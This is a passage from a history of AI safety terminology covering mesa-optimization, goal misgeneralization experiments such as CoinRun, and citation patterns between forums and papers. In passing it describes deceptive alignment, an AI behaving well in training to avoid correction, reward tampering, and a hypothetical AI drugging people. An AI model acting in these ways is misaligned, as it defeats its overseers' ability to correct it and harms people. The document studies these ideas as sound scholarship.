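The first formula contains the policy but not *M*, so training affects the mesa-objective only through the behavior that objective produces. In another of their examples, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward comes when the lamp lights up. The delay shows that the reward is for the light. But a model whose mesa-objective is light and one whose mesa-objective is pressing buttons both press as often as they can, so training can't distinguish them.

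A mesa-objective can therefore be a proxy in the same sense as a reward function, except that it comes from training instead of from a designer. "Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of a cleaning robot whose objective is to get as much dust as possible into its vacuum cleaner. It cleans floors well until it discovers that it can vacuum the soil out of a potted plant. Another robot's objective is to minimize the amount of stuff in existence, and it cleans because it wrongly believes that cleaning destroys dirt. It would stop once it learned more about the world. The most dangerous kind of pseudo-alignment the paper discusses is deceptive alignment, in which a model with a different goal behaves well in training so that training doesn't change that goal.

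### What changed between the two definitions

The two texts agree that optimization can produce a new optimizer whose goals differ from the original ones. They differ on almost everything else.

| | Arbital | Hubinger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What applies the pressure | Any optimization process, including natural selection and an AGI | A base optimizer, usually a training algorithm |
| What is under pressure | Any "dynamic system" | A learned model |
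| What counts as the new optimizer | Anything that has become an optimizer, with no definition of "optimizer" | A model that searches, using an objective it represents explicitly |
| Subagents | Included | Excluded |
| Where the advanced AI stands | It produces the daemon | It is the mesa-optimizer |

The difference in the last row is easy to miss because both texts use the same analogy. In Arbital's version, the AGI takes the place of natural selection and might lose control to something it has created. In the 2019 version, the training algorithm takes the place of natural selection and the AI takes the place of humans. Dai's message had been closer to the 2019 version in this respect, since it compared people's brains to the AI and genes to its designers.

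In a passage headed "Possible misunderstanding", Hubinger and colleagues write that a mesa-optimizer is the whole neural network and not "some emergent subagent inside that neural network". They also generally assume that the base optimizer is a simple algorithm, not an intelligent agent that chooses to create another agent. The new term therefore covers neither Taylor's aliens nor her tree of subagents. They add in a footnote that some of the paper's arguments still apply when an agent creates a subagent, but they don't develop those arguments there.

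The first of Arbital's four conditions, that the pressure is too weak, has only a loose counterpart in the paper. Hubinger and colleagues look less at the total amount of pressure than at the variety of situations the model has to handle. Their simple model gives the training algorithm *P* bits of optimization power, where one bit is enough to halve the set of remaining options. It can spend *f*(*x*) bits on producing a model that does *x* bits of searching whenever it acts. The rest goes into tuning the model's behavior directly, and the algorithm has to divide this among *N* situations that each require a different policy. The total for each situation is

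(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*.

For example, let *P* be 10,000 and *f*(*x*) be *x*². With two situations, the best choice is *x* = 1, and nearly all of the 5,000 or so bits per situation come from tuning. With 100 situations, the best choice is *x* = 50, which gives 50 bits of search and 75 bits of tuning per situation. With 200 situations, the training algorithm does best by putting everything into search. The optimization pressure is the same in all three cases, so "heavy optimization pressure" alone is a poor guide to when an optimizer will appear.

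Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that this model makes many questionable assumptions. If it is roughly right, designers can make mesa-optimizers less likely by training many narrow systems instead of one general system. A system trained only on tic-tac-toe, for example, can play perfectly by following simple rules, without searching.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" has a close counterpart to Arbital's second condition, a system too limited to contain a daemon. It says that a model that learns the answer to every input separately can never be a mesa-optimizer, and that models able to represent more algorithms should be more likely to become one. It also describes a drawback of limited models that isn't in Arbital's account. A small model may be unable to represent the base objective accurately, so if it becomes a mesa-optimizer, its objective will only approximate the base objective.

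The third condition has almost disappeared, because an ordinary training algorithm doesn't understand daemons. The nearest idea in the paper is a base optimizer that reasons about each model's internal workings, or even proves things about them, before selecting one. Hubinger and colleagues note that people might have to train this base optimizer with a third optimizer, which could have the same problem.

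Inner alignment covers part of Arbital's fourth condition, which was that subagents should share the original AI's goals, low impact, restraint and shutdown button. Inner alignment requires only that a model's own objective match the base objective. If the base objective rewards low impact, an aligned model will pursue that too. But a shutdown button lets people stop a system whatever its objective is, and inner alignment doesn't require one.

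### The analogy with evolution

Hubinger and colleagues criticized the term "optimization daemon" because it came from discussions of humans and evolution, but they still used evolution as an illustration. They describe evolution as a base optimizer that selects for genetic fitness, and human brains as mesa-optimizers with other objectives. To show the difference, they give the example of a person deciding not to have children. Dai had earlier used falling birth rates to illustrate the same point.

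*Risks from Learned Optimization* says in a footnote that its analogy between evolution and training isn't expected "to live up to intense scrutiny". It offers the analogy as an illustration and, to some extent, as proof that one optimizer can produce another. The paper also uses it to explain why training might favor proxies. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would avoid stubbing its toe only after working out that the injury slightly reduced its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Simply disliking pain takes much less thought, so evolution favored the dislike. Training might likewise give a model convenient goals that usually lead to reward, instead of the goal of reward itself.

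Arbital had used human evolution as its main evidence. The 2019 paper relied less on that analogy and gave separate arguments about tasks and training algorithms, which readers could dispute without discussing evolution.

### Is the definition too narrow?

One critic on the forums objected to the definition's requirement of an explicit search. The critic argued that it excludes humans, the paper's most memorable example of mesa-optimizers, because presumably no part of the brain explicitly stores an objective that people then try to maximize.

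The critic also pointed out that a system can fail in the same way without searching. A small neural network trained in a simple world of keys and chests learned to go to the nearest key, as a system with the goal of collecting keys would, although such a network does no explicit search. Similarly, the red-door agent could end up at the same chair whether it planned its route or merely turned toward red patches. The critic therefore preferred the term "malign generalization", which describes the failure regardless of how the system works inside. Another researcher, who had discussed the question with the critic beforehand, agreed and thought it very unlikely that most powerful AI systems would be optimizers in the paper's sense.

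Hubinger and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They worried about systems that push the world toward a coherent but unsafe objective, and they conceded in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that.

Evan Hubinger defended the definition in a 2021 interview on AXRP. He wanted to ask how likely training is to produce an optimizer, and thought this was hard to answer without knowing what an optimizer looks like inside. The host, Daniel Filan, objected that training selects mostly on behavior, so a definition based on behavior might be easier to use. Hubinger agreed that training works this way but considered it part of the problem. If two models behave identically in training, which one training produces must depend on the algorithm's built-in bias toward some kinds of model, such as simple ones. To predict the result, a researcher has to know how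 simple each model is internally.

That is a good reason to study search separately, but it doesn't account for the key-seeking network, which had the wrong goal without any search. Later researchers called this wider class of failures goal misgeneralization.

Hubinger later conceded in a forum discussion that the 2019 terms, though still "really good, for the specific case" they describe, were not general enough for every way of training a model. GPT-3, for example, learned by predicting text. People who are optimistic about such models usually hope they will learn something better than a drive to predict accurately, so they don't want the model's objective to match its training objective perfectly. Hubinger thought this was a problem only for the distinction between inner and outer alignment, and that unintended mesa-optimization was still a useful idea.

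The definition was also hard to apply. "Concrete Problems" had proposed experiments along with its new names, but Hubinger and colleagues deliberately offered theoretical arguments instead of examples. They expected mesa-optimization mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. They also thought it would be hard to tell whether a model was a mesa-optimizer, because researchers understood little of what happens inside neural networks and had no general, precise definition of "optimizer".

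### How the wiki changed its entry

The forum nevertheless adopted the new term. The old wiki entry defined daemons as optimizers that "result from heavy optimization pressure on a different system". The revision history on LessWrong shows that editors replaced this definition with one for mesa-optimization, in which a learned model is itself an optimizer.

The editors made the change in stages. In one version, they still called humans "optimization daemons of natural selection", but in the next sentence they warned that an AGI might produce "mesa-optimizers that break alignment". That sentence used the new name but kept Arbital's idea that the AGI produces them. The editors later rewrote it so that a base optimizer, such as a training algorithm, produces the mesa-optimizer.

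One revision of the LessWrong entry said that humans were "arguably" a mesa-optimizer. The current version drops "arguably" and says that humans are "therefore mesa-optimizers of natural selection", despite the objection that they may not fit the definition. It names the 2019 paper as the primary reference and lists "optimization daemons" among the earlier names.

The wiki's "Mesa Optimization" entry still mentions Dai's 2003 message, the Arbital page and Taylor's posts, so a reader who knows only the new term can find the old arguments. Dai had largely forgotten his message until he saw it mentioned there.

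## What mesa-optimization came to mean in later papers

After 2019, some researchers kept the word "mesa-optimization" but used it for small networks that carry out a known learning algorithm, whether or not the result could be dangerous. Others studied the danger of a trained system that competently pursues the wrong goal. They gave this a new name, "goal misgeneralization", because they could observe it without first finding an optimizer inside the network.

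### Gradient descent inside a transformer

Language models can pick up a task from their prompt without any change to their parameters, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, after a list of English words with French translations, a model will usually translate the next word. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) proposed that the model runs a learning algorithm of its own during the forward pass, the computation that turns an input into an output.

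Most language models are transformers, which process text as a series of tokens and update each token using the others. In an attention layer, each token has a "query", which the layer compares with the "keys" of the other tokens. The layer then adds up those tokens' "values", giving more weight to closer matches. Before adding them, standard attention passes the match scores through a function called softmax. Von Oswald and colleagues left out this step, which gives "linear attention".

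Suppose the prompt shows that an input of 1 gives 2 and an input of 2 gives 4, then asks about an input of 3. Gradient descent could fit a line *y* = *wx* by starting at *w* = 0 and repeatedly adjusting *w* to reduce the squared error. With *N* examples and a step size of η, each step adds to *w*

(η/*N*) × sum of (*y* − *wx*)*x*.

If η is 0.3, the first step adds 0.15 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1.5. The line now predicts 4.5 for an input of 3. The right answer is 6, so one step covers three-quarters of the distance.

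A linear attention layer can reach 4.5 without calculating *w* by doing the same multiplications in a different order. The query is the new input (3), the keys are the example inputs (1 and 2), and the values are the example outputs (2 and 4). Multiplying the query by each key gives match strengths of 3 and 6. Multiplying each strength by its value and adding gives 3 × 2 + 6 × 4 = 30, and scaling by 0.15 gives 4.5.

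The layer also subtracts the line's prediction from each example output, which leaves 0.5 and 1. A second layer does the same with these remainders and adds 1.125 to the prediction, for a total of 5.625, exactly what a second step of gradient descent would give.

The construction proves only that a transformer could work this way. To see whether training produces such a layer, von Oswald and colleagues trained a layer on regression problems, mostly with ten examples of ten input numbers each. Every problem had a new random rule, so the layer could not memorize the answers. On 10,000 new problems, its predictions almost matched those of the hand-built layer.

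Two different algorithms can make the same predictions, so "Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent" also compared the weights. After correcting for scale, it averaged the trained weights with hand-built weights that implement gradient descent, and the resulting layer performed just as well as either. The trained layer and gradient descent also got worse in the same way on inputs outside the training range.

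The evidence is weaker for larger models. Transformers with five linear layers did better than five steps of ordinary gradient descent. They closely matched a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step, but only after the researchers had tuned ten extra numbers. Averaging the weights no longer worked. The match was worse with softmax attention than with linear attention.

### From regression to predicting sequences

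Those models were almost certain to learn from examples, because they were trained to do nothing else. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to predict the next item in a sequence, as language models do. Each sequence was a list of numbers from a new, random simulated physical system, so to predict well, a model had to work out that system's rule from the items it had already seen.

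The first layer learned to combine each item with the one before it, which gave later layers pairs of example inputs and outputs. A single linear layer given such pairs learned to perform one step of gradient descent almost exactly. In deeper linear models, the researchers could replace the 3,200 parameters in each attention head with 16 and lose almost no accuracy. For full transformers, their evidence came more from performance. As the sequence grew longer, a seven-layer model's error fell almost exactly as it did for seven steps of their theoretical algorithm. They had tuned that algorithm to predict well rather than to imitate the transformer.

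Von Oswald and colleagues called this mechanism a mesa-optimizer "to emphasize that it is acquired through training". They cited Hubinger and colleagues for the term and offered their model as a concrete toy example of the 2019 theory.

One result comes close to the original worry because, in the 2019 vocabulary, it is a harmless example of an inner objective that suited the training data but not a new task. Von Oswald and colleagues gave the trained models ordinary regression problems, written as alternating inputs and outputs. Because the models had learned that each item follows from the one before, they also treated each output as an example of how to predict the next input, although the two were unrelated, and their answers suffered. A trained separator token between the pairs helped considerably. The researchers used this effect to explain why a language model's error sometimes rises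 briefly before it falls as the prompt gets longer.

In *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied when training produces this kind of optimizer. They analyzed one linear attention layer on sequences in which a fixed rule turns each item into the next. They proved that training produces a layer that performs one step of gradient descent if the numbers in the first item are independent and average zero, and the layer's initial weights have a certain simple structure. Training generally doesn't produce such a layer if every sequence starts with a list of ones.

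Even when the optimizer appears, it can be bad at its job. Suppose the first item's numbers come from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. On long sequences, the layer multiplies the correct prediction for each number by

*x*²/(5σ²),

where *x* is that number's starting value. A number that starts at σ gets a prediction one-fifth of the correct size, and one that starts at 3σ gets a prediction nearly twice the correct size. The average is one-fifth. The layer has to use the same step size for every number, and training favors one that suits unusually large numbers because they contribute most to the squared error. If each sequence instead starts with a single nonzero number of a fixed size, the same layer learns to predict correctly.

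Zheng and colleagues wrote that they "do not see a direct social impact" of their theory. That is fair for a proof about one layer, but Hubinger and colleagues had introduced the term "mesa-optimization" in a paper about the risks of advanced AI.

### An optimizer built in on purpose

If transformers learn to fit a model to their prompt, designers can add a layer that does this better. The later paper by von Oswald and colleagues introduced the "mesa-layer", an attention layer that finds the best-fitting linear model in one step, with a small penalty for large coefficients. In the earlier example, without the penalty, it would find *w* = 2 immediately and answer 6. A transformer with one softmax layer and one mesa-layer predicted the simulated sequences better than a standard transformer with seven attention layers. However, a mesa-layer has to process a sequence in order, which makes training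 slower on current hardware.

The name "mesa-layer" is odd because the researchers designed the layer's optimizer rather than letting it emerge from training. They also wrote its objective, which removes much of the uncertainty that worried Hubinger and colleagues. Training still determines which features of the input the layer uses as keys, values and queries, so it affects the layer's prediction target.

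It is also debatable whether the learned versions satisfy the 2019 definition, which requires a search for options that score high on an explicitly represented objective. Training did produce them, and researchers can write down the objective that their calculations reduce. But the single layer in the example got 4.5 by multiplying and adding a few numbers, without calculating the squared error of a line or comparing one line with another. The same calculation is a weighted sum of the example outputs, and von Oswald and colleagues note its close connection to kernel smoothing, a standard way of predicting from similar past cases. A stack of layers is more like a search, since each layer improves on the previous fit.

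The options also differ, since these transformers fit a line to data, while an agent that plans a route through a maze chooses actions for where they lead. One forum commenter, linking to a discussion of the first paper, argued that much of the safety concern disappears if training doesn't produce "consequentialist" mesa-optimizers, which choose actions for their results.

In this line of research, the two objectives could no longer seriously conflict. The outer objective rewards accurate predictions, and the inner one rewards fitting the data that those predictions depend on. A poor fit makes the predictions worse, but the transformer has no plan that would benefit from bad predictions. Researchers did gain a trained model in which they could find the optimizer by reading the weights, which Hubinger and colleagues had not been able to provide.

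### The CoinRun experiment

The researchers who still had the original worry started with behavior. In a forum post separate from the one presenting their experiments, they contrasted what they called Hubinger and colleagues' "objective-focused approach" with a "generalization-focused approach". Generalization is how well a system's training carries over to new situations.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) first released their experiments as *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. An announcement from Oregon State University's Alignment Reading Group preserves the old abstract, which describes an agent that keeps its capabilities in new conditions "yet pursues the wrong objective". When they published the work at a 2022 conference as *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they changed "objective" to "goal" in the abstract. Rohin Shah had proposed the new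 name.

CoinRun is a video game with randomly generated levels. The player starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, the only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, with the coin always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

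Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Even without this change, the coin had some influence on the agent's behavior, because the agent missed it less often than the researchers calculated for an agent that could not see it.

The agent could have been heading for the wall instead of just moving right. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. The agent reached it 114 times and kept going every time. The network also had a critic, which learned to estimate future reward and helped train the part that chose actions. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and whether the coin was visible made no significant difference to them. Neither part had learned to value the coin properly. The part that chose actions had learned to move right, and the critic had learned to value getting to the wall.

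In another test, the researchers trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89% of the time. The target in training had always been both yellow and a line, so choosing the gem was a mistake only if the designer wanted the agent to find lines.

*CoinRun* (2023) reports a different remedy. Its agent keeps training without reward in levels where the coin has moved, and learns to go for the coin. This is an easier test than the original, in which the agent saw no such levels before evaluation.

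### Testing for a goal without looking inside

Langosco and colleagues use "goal misgeneralization" for cases where an agent still acts capably in a new environment but earns little reward, apparently because it is pursuing a different reward. To identify it, an observer needs to know the training reward and see how the agent behaves when conditions change. The observer doesn't need to find a search algorithm in the network, whereas having to find one was the main obstacle to testing for mesa-optimization.

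"Appears to pursue" still needs a definition, since an observer can invent a goal for almost any behavior. Langosco and colleagues compare how probable an agent's path would be if it were heading for some goal with how probable it would be if the agent were a "device" that follows fixed reactions to what is in front of it. If the reward is low but the path is more probable under the goal explanation, the policy has misgeneralized its goal.

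They tried this on a grid. The numbers below are the negative logarithms of each path's probability, so a lower number means a better explanation.

| Path | As an agent | As a device |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 |
| Wanders after starting somewhere new | 72 | 69 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 |

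The method correctly treats the second path as purposeful and the third as a failure of ability. But the researchers wrote the rules that generated these paths, so this tested the definition, not a trained network. They say the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. Their description of the CoinRun agent therefore depends on the simpler tests, such as the passable wall.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, removed the requirement for reinforcement learning. In their definition, a system misgeneralizes if it has the abilities needed for the intended goal but its behavior fits some other goal. They count an ability as present if a little extra training or a better prompt would bring it out. They don't require the system to represent a goal internally or want to pursue one.

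Shah and colleagues describe an agent that has to visit colored spheres in the right order. In training it often had a partner that knew the order, so it learned to follow the partner. When they replaced the partner with one that always took a wrong order, the agent followed it and kept collecting penalties, although it could observe them. It did far worse than an agent moving at random, which shows how competence can make a wrong goal more harmful.

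The change in conditions can also come from the agent's own success. In another game, an agent earns reward for apples and can pick up shields against monsters. Shah and colleagues trained it for 25 steps at a time, when there were nearly always monsters around, then let it play for 200. It often destroyed all the monsters but went on collecting shields it no longer needed, and so collected fewer apples. An agent trained for 100 steps at a time had also trained without monsters around, and it did not make this mistake.

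Shah and colleagues' language-model example used Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. The prompt contained ten conversations in which the model asked the user for the values of two unknowns and then evaluated their sum. When they then gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked, "What's 6?" Their explanation is that it had learned to ask at least one question before answering. This fits the definition, but a reader could just as well call it copying the pattern of the examples. The definition doesn't distinguish between the two descriptions because it depends only on behavior.

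They were less sure about InstructGPT, a model trained on people's preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, which gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. It may have learned to be informative because most of its training questions were innocent. But the people rating its answers were told to put helpfulness first, so they might have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the training signal itself was faulty. An observer can see what a language model does without looking inside it, but applying the definition also requires knowing what the training rewarded.

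Later papers kept the term mesa-optimization alongside the newer "goal misgeneralization" but disagreed on how the two relate. Shah and colleagues describe mesa-optimization as a type of goal misgeneralization, but under the 2019 definition a model that searches for ways to achieve the right objective is also a mesa-optimizer. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two more carefully, saying that either can occur without the other and that their experiments don't demonstrate mesa-optimization. They also mention a danger that goal misgeneralization doesn't cover, which is a mesa-optimizer that pursues the right objective by bad means, such as a forecaster that makes its predictions come true.

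### The dispute over "misgeneralization"

Later papers used "goal misgeneralization" more broadly. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives the example of a system that plans using a model of the world and a model of reward. A better model of the world would normally make the system more reliable, but if its model of reward is wrong, it will pursue the wrong goal more competently. The paper then extends the discussion to "internally-represented goals", which Langosco and Shah had made unnecessary. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) even treats reward tampering as a possible kind of goal misgeneralization. That is hard to reconcile with the requirement of low reward, unless the reward the agent gets by tampering is ignored.

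Nate Soares of MIRI objected to the term in a forum post, *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*. He described two AIs that both tell jokes, buy people flowers and listen to their troubles during training:

- One cares about making people happy, but has the wrong idea of happiness. Once it is powerful enough, it locks everyone in separate cells and fills them with opiates.
- The other never aimed at happiness. Its kindness came from a balance of other desires, such as for energy and memory, and it stops being kind when greater abilities upset that balance.

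Soares thought people were using one word for two different problems, and named "The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective" as an example. One problem is an AI that needs a better concept of happiness, and the other is an AI that doesn't care about that concept at all. He worried that people who confused the two would dismiss both because a smarter AI would surely know what "happy" means, even though knowing what people mean doesn't make an AI pursue it.

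He considered "misgeneralization" misleading for both AIs, but especially for the second. He argued that humans who invented condoms were not misapplying a concept of genetic fitness, because natural selection had never given them that concept as a goal.

One of the CoinRun researchers replied that their definition already separated the two. If the designers reward an AI for making people happy and it does so with opiates, it still scores well on the training objective, so the fault is in the specification, and only the second AI has misgeneralized. The researcher conceded that the definition had many flaws. For example, an agent's goal might concern things outside the environment for which the designers defined a reward. But the researcher knew of no alternative that didn't have similarly large flaws.

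Another commenter objected that "misgeneralization" suggests there is a naturally correct way to generalize, and tentatively suggested "malgeneralization", but worried that it sounded like "malicious generalization". A defender of the existing term compared it to a programmer saying that her software did the wrong thing, meaning only that it didn't do what she had planned. This is a good defense, but it requires the designer to have had a plan for the new situation.

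The behavioral approach no longer explained why a system ends up with one goal instead of another. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they can say only that training could produce either the intended goal or a wrong one, not which to expect. Hubinger and colleagues had at least tried to work out which tasks and training methods would favor an optimizer. The behavioral approach also gives no early warning of an AI that behaves well to avoid correction. Shah and colleagues include such an AI among their hypothetical examples, but during training it would behave just like an AI with the intended goal.

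A system's behavior doesn't reliably show whether it has one mistaken goal or several competing tendencies. The CoinRun agent's behavior suggested a single goal of moving right. Langosco and colleagues had to examine the critic's estimates, which aren't visible in gameplay, to find that it assigned value to something else.

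## Why authors changed the names, and whom later papers cite

Some of the people who renamed these ideas explained why. Observers have suggested other motives, mostly to do with how academics regarded the subject.

### The reasons authors gave

In 2016 the stated reason was precision. Amodei and colleagues complained of speculative discussions that "lack precision", and Olah called it "essential to ground concerns in real machine learning research". Both criticized a way of arguing rather than any particular word. "Concrete Problems" kept "wireheading" as a name for one kind of reward hacking.

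Later authors objected to some of the existing terms. Hubinger and colleagues thought "optimization daemon" made software sound like a person, and a commenter, probably Everitt, wanted self-explanatory terms. Kei Nishimura-Gasparian wanted a word for cheating that applied regardless of how a model had been trained.

Wanting to keep a distance from talk of superintelligence explains the choice of terms in the 2016 paper better than in the 2019 one. Amodei and colleagues said openly that they wanted to avoid extreme scenarios. Hubinger and colleagues replaced the forum's word but kept the forum's concern, putting "Risks" and "Advanced Machine Learning Systems" in their title and discussing deceptive alignment.

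None of these explanations mentions reviewers. Authors may well have considered how a reviewer would react to "daemon", but this is an inference from what academics thought of the subject.

### What academics thought of the subject

In *Transcript*, Conn (2016) introduced an interview with Amodei by recalling that she had watched all four White House symposia on AI that summer and noticed how often researchers insisted that talks should cover only short-term issues. She was likely to notice such remarks because she worked for the Future of Life Institute, which was concerned about long-term risks and had supported Christiano's work on "Concrete Problems". If she was right about the mood, a paper about a cleaning robot had a better chance with that audience than one about superintelligence.

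In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compares their attitude to the suspicion people feel toward someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Krueger and Saphra were talking about a community and its beliefs. A plainer name might have helped an author get past that suspicion, but neither says that anyone chose a name for that reason.

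Krueger had also asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual machine-learning venues. According to his 2023 LessWrong post, they tended to say that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, that they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, or that they were too busy and nobody wanted to. Only the second answer concerns language, and it may explain why the renaming was done by people like Amodei and Christiano, who were familiar with both forum posts and machine-learning papers.

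Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe what "Concrete Problems" (2016) did rather than what its authors intended. They write that it "operationalized" philosophical concerns from Bostrom and Yudkowsky as a technical research agenda. They relate side effects to Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that makes paperclips, and reward hacking to Yudkowsky's scenarios of deceptive goal-seeking.

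Amodei and colleagues had named different precursors: Armstrong's "low impact agents" for side effects, and wireheading for reward hacking. The later history keeps the famous names and drops both older terms. A reader who relied on that history would look for the origins of reward hacking in arguments about deception and miss Ring and Orseau's delusion box, where the agent has nobody to deceive.

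### Complaints about jargon and about academic wording

Critics of the forums complain mostly about isolation, of which vocabulary is a small part. Krueger wrote that some unsupported claims on LessWrong lead established researchers to place its users on "mount stupid", where a beginner knows least and feels most confident. Transformer adds that researchers need "significant trust" from existing members to join the Alignment Forum, and that working on alignment professionally isn't enough. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also pays for a good deal of AI safety research, so this criticism comes from fairly close to the field.

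Some researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle text, complain about newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a neural network. They say these newcomers "don't meaningfully engage" with mainstream academic venues and so "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods. Unfamiliar vocabulary makes this easier to do, because somebody who knows a method only by its new name won't find the older papers by searching for that name.

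The researchers Transformer interviewed also gave reasons for avoiding academic venues. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety group Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he compared to three years in most other fields. Forum posts get detailed replies much sooner. A term can therefore spread, draw objections and be revised on the forums before a paper using it could be published.

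Forum writers have made the opposite complaint, that academic wording weakens an idea, but usually about one term at a time. One worried that readers of "Concrete Problems" would miss something about side effects in more powerful AI, and Nate Soares thought that "misgeneralization" obscured the difference between two problems. Neither objected to technical language itself, which forum writers often use.

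Academic prose can also put forum readers off. When a user posted the abstract and introduction of Ahmed and colleagues' *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024) on LessWrong, one commenter found the introduction "fairly hard to read" and could not tell what the main point was. In another comment, a user proposed reformatting papers and abstracts for the site. Changing one word in a title does little to make long blocks of text easier to read or the main point easier to find.

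### Three reference lists

Reference lists show whom later authors credit. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to penalize side effects, and *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) reviews such penalties. Both use the newer name, "side effects". Africa and Ting kept the old word "wireheading", which makes their list a useful comparison. Three lists are far too few to show how often authors cite forums, but they show some of the ways credit passes from one source to another.

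| | Krakovna and colleagues | Lindner and colleagues | Africa and Ting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name for the problem | Side effects | Negative side effects | Wireheading |
| Works cited | 26 | 25 | 26 |
| LessWrong, Arbital or SL4 pages | None | None | None |
| "Concrete Problems" | Cited | Cited | Cited |
| Older sources for the idea | A 1969 paper on the "frame problem" | The same 1969 paper | The 1954 rat experiment, Yudkowsky (2001), Ring and Orseau (2011) |

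Armstrong's 2012 post on reduced impact is in neither of the side-effects papers' reference lists. Krakovna and colleagues do cite websites, including a page about gridworld experiments and DeepMind's online article on specification gaming, and they thank Armstrong for feedback on their drafts. But they cite forum writers for their papers rather than their posts. They cite Armstrong's paper with Levinstein, though only for its definition of doing nothing, and a workshop paper on a different subject by Jessica Taylor, who wrote the forum posts about daemons and subagents.

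Lindner and colleagues start their history with "Concrete Problems". They write that several concrete approaches have appeared "since then", and they first describe Armstrong and Levinstein's, which they date to 2017. Amodei and colleagues had credited Armstrong's 2012 post with describing the problem, but a reader of the review would conclude that Armstrong had developed a suggestion of theirs. Readers can still find the post through the references in "Concrete Problems", but nothing in the review suggests a reason to look there.

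Some of the old arguments continued to appear after this change of credit. Lindner and colleagues note that an impact measure should tolerate the small changes in the weather that any movement causes, but not a hurricane. In 2012, a commenter had raised the weather as an objection to Armstrong's proposal. Lindner and colleagues also argue that an impact measure needs some account of which effects are bad. In their example, an AI running a chemical plant loses reward for the mass of waste it releases, so it may choose a reaction that makes a little toxic waste over one that makes a lot of harmless oxygen.

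Much the same argument had appeared on Arbital, with a nuclear plant and its radioactivity as the example. Lindner and colleagues present the argument as their own and cite no forum discussion of it. They may have reached it independently, since the earlier version is on a wiki under another name and is easy to miss.

The newer papers also connected side effects to decades of earlier AI research outside the forums. The frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969, is how to state everything an action leaves unchanged. A programmer who tells a robot what happens when it moves a box doesn't want to add that the walls keep their color and the vase stays where it is. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a designer faces a similar list when trying to say what the robot should leave alone.

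### What a citation to Yudkowsky passed on

Africa and Ting cite more of the early history, perhaps because they found it through the old name. But they cite Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* as the last of seven works supporting the statement that researchers have discussed wireheading extensively in theory. They don't mention his argument that an AI with goals about the world would not wirehead.

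Africa and Ting write that the term "wireheading" originates from experiments on rats. Yudkowsky correctly credits it to Larry Niven's science fiction, and a work in Africa and Ting's own reference list gives that origin. Their definition of wireheading cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence* under his first name, as "Nick 2014", which makes the source hard to trace.

A paper can therefore cite a source and keep its name for an idea but drop the argument, or repeat the argument without citing anyone for it. When Roytburg and Miller studied how research communities connect, they counted joint authorship instead of citations, partly because of a related worry that citations are noisy evidence of what authors have taken from one another.

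### How separate the forums and the papers were

*Researching Alignment Research* (Kirchner et al., 2022) analyzed forum posts and preprints together and found that theoretical work appeared mostly on the forum and applied work mostly in preprints. Researchers used different media to exchange ideas quickly, but this made the field hard for newcomers to survey. The split between theoretical and applied work would produce reference lists like those in papers on side effects even if nobody disliked forum posts, because researchers writing applied papers look for earlier methods to compare with and find them in other applied papers.

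The LessWrong post *Unintentional AI safety research* cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the respondents called the Alignment Forum their primary platform for sharing research, though the survey may overrepresent people who already liked the forum. By comparison, the post notes that 15,920 people submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2019. An idea familiar to nearly everyone on the forum could therefore still be new to most of the people who might review a paper about it.

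Ahmed and colleagues describe a single "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge, and dispute the picture of two separate worlds. They say this community works through web forums, safety research papers, forecasting, and prize competitions. They imagine a computer science student who finds the forums, takes a job building language models, and in her spare time reads safety papers posted on those forums.

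The forums and the papers had many of the same authors but different readers. Christiano wrote both a blog and part of "Concrete Problems", Garrabrant turned his own post into a paper, and Armstrong commented on drafts by people who cited only his papers. Because the authors knew both versions, the name changes mattered mainly to readers who arrived later and knew only the papers.

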